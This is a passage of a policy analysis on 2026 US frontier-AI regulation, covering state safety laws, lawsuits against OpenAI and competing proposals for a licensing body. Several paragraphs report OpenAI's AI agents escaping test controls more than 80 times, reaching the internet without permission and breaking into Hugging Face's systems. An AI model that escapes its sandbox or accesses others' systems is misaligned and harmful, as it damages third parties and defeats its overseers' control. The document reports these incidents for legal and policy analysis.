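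Other states may go further than New York and California, which both dropped a requirement for third-party evaluation under pressure from industry. Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved in its June 2026 comparison, includes that requirement, as does an early-stage Michigan bill. Illinois could therefore be the first state where it becomes clear whether there are enough competent evaluators.

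### Lawsuits after the Hugging Face intrusion

California has responded to the intrusion mainly through older laws. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices. Public nuisance law is much older and covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as polluting a river. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models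 under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that the company broke its own internal policies.

Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state wants a court order to stop the harm, repayment of profits and a fine of $2,500 per violation. The total fine depends on how the court counts violations. If each of the more than 80 incidents in the complaint counted as one violation, the fine would be little more than $200,000. If the court counted every user OpenAI had misled, the fine could be enormous. OpenAI responded that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major developer faces.

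If the court in this case agrees that OpenAI misled people about its testing, other developers will have to treat the voluntary safety policies they publish as promises that a state can enforce. They might respond by testing more carefully or by publishing less. SB 53 limits how much large developers can withhold, because it requires them to publish a framework.

The investigation has already produced information that voluntary disclosure had not. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. But the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security and requires it to keep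 the full versions for five years, but does not provide for routine inspections of them. A regulator with staff stationed inside the company, as at nuclear plants, would not have to start by requesting documents after an accident.

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on a state law in force since January. The law prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

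That law removes an obvious defence, but OpenAI may have another. The passage of the computer crime law quoted in the complaint covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes such access, so OpenAI could argue that it didn't know what its agents were doing. The nonprofit could reply that OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May. A court would then have to decide whether knowing that agents sometimes escape amounts to knowing that they would break into another company. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

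In November, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that reports of autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control grew from dozens to thousands after the July intrusion. The complaint seeks a court order, not compensation. If the plaintiffs won, a judge might have to specify safety procedures for most of the American frontier AI industry, with help from the experts each side brought. Judges have less technical support for this than any of the regulators discussed so far.

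Florida had already sued OpenAI, and Sam Altman personally, in June over harm it attributes to ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including negligence, product liability and public nuisance. Product liability could matter most for the wider industry, since a company that sells a defective product can often be liable even if it took reasonable care.

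These cases will test Shavell's argument about liability. The victims of the Hugging Face intrusion could identify who was responsible, and OpenAI can afford to pay for the damage, so the usual reasons liability fails don't apply. Liability would face a much harder test if somebody used a model to make a weapon. Courts are also slow, and developers will have replaced the models involved several times before an appeal court rules on any of the 2026 cases.

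Federal regulators may also act. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball mentions reports from late September that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe into OpenAI and other developers.

### Who could block a release

No US state law lets an official stop a developer that has filed the required papers from releasing a model. The federal government has no general power to block releases either, but it has found ways to intervene. After Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House considered requiring the most capable models to pass a government review. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of models being "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The June executive order made the review voluntary.

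Yet CSIS reports that on 12 June the government used export controls to block people who weren't US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes this as one of two cases of improvised regulation that summer, the other involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Export controls were designed to keep technology from foreign rivals, so they are a poor substitute for a safety review. Americans can misuse a model too, and developers can't prepare for a decision without published criteria for it.

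The heads of three leading developers have each proposed something more orderly.

| Proposal | Model | Who would specify the tests | Who could block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency | The agency, from the first day |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Nobody at first; later the body might, by controlling access to the market |
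| Sam Altman, OpenAI | International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum | The forum's members, by withholding models or markets from those it doesn't certify |

All three want outsiders to test frontier models before public release. Axios quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" on third-party testing as a source of standards for policy. This is a considerable change from 2025, when industry opposition led legislators in California and New York to remove outside testing from their bills. The companies would not necessarily accept every version of such testing, because agreeing on who may reject a model is harder than agreeing that someone should test it.

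Amodei's agency would have the clearest authority, but it would also need the most expertise. If it couldn't hire enough testers, it might have to rely on developers' own staff, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing's. A wrong refusal could also do harm by delaying a model that would have helped doctors or protected computer systems from attack.

The body Hassabis proposes would find it easier to pay for experts, but its voluntary start is a weakness. Until the government made the body's approval a condition of entering the market, it would, unlike FINRA, have no power over companies that chose not to take part. The developers most likely to fail its tests would have the most reason not to take part. A voluntary period could still be useful to find out which tests work, particularly if the law set an end date.

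Altman's forum addresses a problem that the other two mostly leave for later. A US agency can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights, which anyone can then download. The forum would certify countries as well as companies, and those that failed would lose access to frontier models and markets. This would work best against countries that depend on American models. China, which develops its own, would lose less by refusing and may not want to join a forum led by the United States. The nuclear agency on which Altman based the forum can inspect sites and report violations, but it relies on governments to punish them.

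The proposals differ less on how detailed the rules should be. In each, the legislature would only create a specialist body and define its powers, and that body would write the tests. Most of the important decisions would therefore be made later, in meetings where developers' staff would probably outnumber all other experts on the subject.

### The case against mandates

That prospect is the main reason to worry about regulatory capture. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, whereas start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Even a rule that protects the public can make it harder for new companies to compete with the ones that proposed it.

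OpenAI's request to California shows how a company can shape a rule while asking for a tougher one. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion well, but it seems to exclude a model that disrupts a website without reading anything confidential, or one that gets into its own developer's systems, although OpenAI also asked for stronger internal security. A legislature could adopt the monitoring requirement and write a broader definition itself.

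CSIS found that the same few companies commented on the US and European frameworks it compared. So did many of the same campaign groups, some with the same charitable funders, and several of the same academics. Companies therefore aren't the only organised influence on these laws, but they seem to have had the most influence, since the bills they opposed most strongly failed or lost their stricter provisions.

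The laws in force protect small companies fairly well. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue has only light duties in California and New York, and New York exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. Open-source developers can publish a model's weights if they meet the same disclosure rules as other developers. SB 1047's shutdown requirement was a more serious threat to open models, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. A federal licensing system could pose a similar threat. If a model had to pass tests for every change that users might make to it, hardly any powerful open model would qualify, and people who study or adapt such models would lose access to them, as would people who misuse them.

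A related objection is that legal definitions go out of date. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, legislators in New York and Michigan tried to cover cheap but capable models. New York's early text referred to distillation, a method of training a small model on a larger one's answers. CSIS notes that this text would not have covered a company that built an equally powerful small model another way. New York later removed the reference to distillation. The final version covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that finds a more efficient way to train may no longer be covered, even as its models become more dangerous.

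Each legislature has prepared for this differently. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The EU's AI Office can designate an individual model without a new law. The European method is faster, but it gives officials more room for mistakes or favouritism.

The Trump administration objects more broadly, arguing since 2025 that burdensome regulation would slow American companies in their competition with China. It prefers voluntary testing. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Three of the five agreements came in the weeks after Mythos, sooner than a legislature could have acted. Companies may also be more open with testers who can't punish them.

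But officials told Axios in private that leaving the industry entirely alone was untenable. In the summer of 2026, the government twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models when voluntary arrangements seemed inadequate, which supports the officials' view. A law that stated when officials could intervene, what evidence they needed and what right of appeal developers had might burden developers less than restrictions invented in an emergency.

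### The dispute over state laws

The administration also wants a lighter national AI law that would override state AI laws, an effect called preemption. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, then recommended limiting some federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules.

An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state laws in court and called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In March 2026, the White House sent Congress an outline for a federal law that would preempt existing and future state AI bills. DWT thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets, partly because the outline specifically mentions state rules on AI development.

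An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a statute from Congress or a victory in court to override one. Congress was still at an impasse in September. SB 53 therefore remains in force in December 2026, and New York's Act is due to take effect in less than a month. States have also become more active. Illinois has approved its own law, and California has sued OpenAI.

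There is a reasonable argument for federal preemption of state AI laws. A model sold in one state is normally available in all of them, and the country gains little from fifty definitions of a frontier developer. An engineer dealing with an emergency should not have to check which states require a report within three days and which allow 15. A single federal regulator could also afford more specialists than a state office can.

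So far, the burden is smaller than the argument suggests. New York copied most of California's text, so a developer can probably use one framework for both states, and a company that meets the 72-hour deadline will also meet the 15-day one. CSIS sees the states as test beds whose experience could help Congress write a better law. But they have little experience yet, and California's first public summary of reported incidents isn't due until January 2027. New York's is due a year later.

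The effect of preemption would depend mostly on what replaced the state laws. A federal statute that required safety frameworks, incident reports and outside tests could improve on all of them. One that overrode the states and relied on voluntary pledges would remove the only American laws that oblige a frontier developer to follow its own safety framework. SB 53 offers a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reports. California can recognise a federal reporting standard at least roughly as strict as its own, and a developer that meets it then satisfies California's reporting rules too. New York's Act has a similar clause, though the state would still want a copy.
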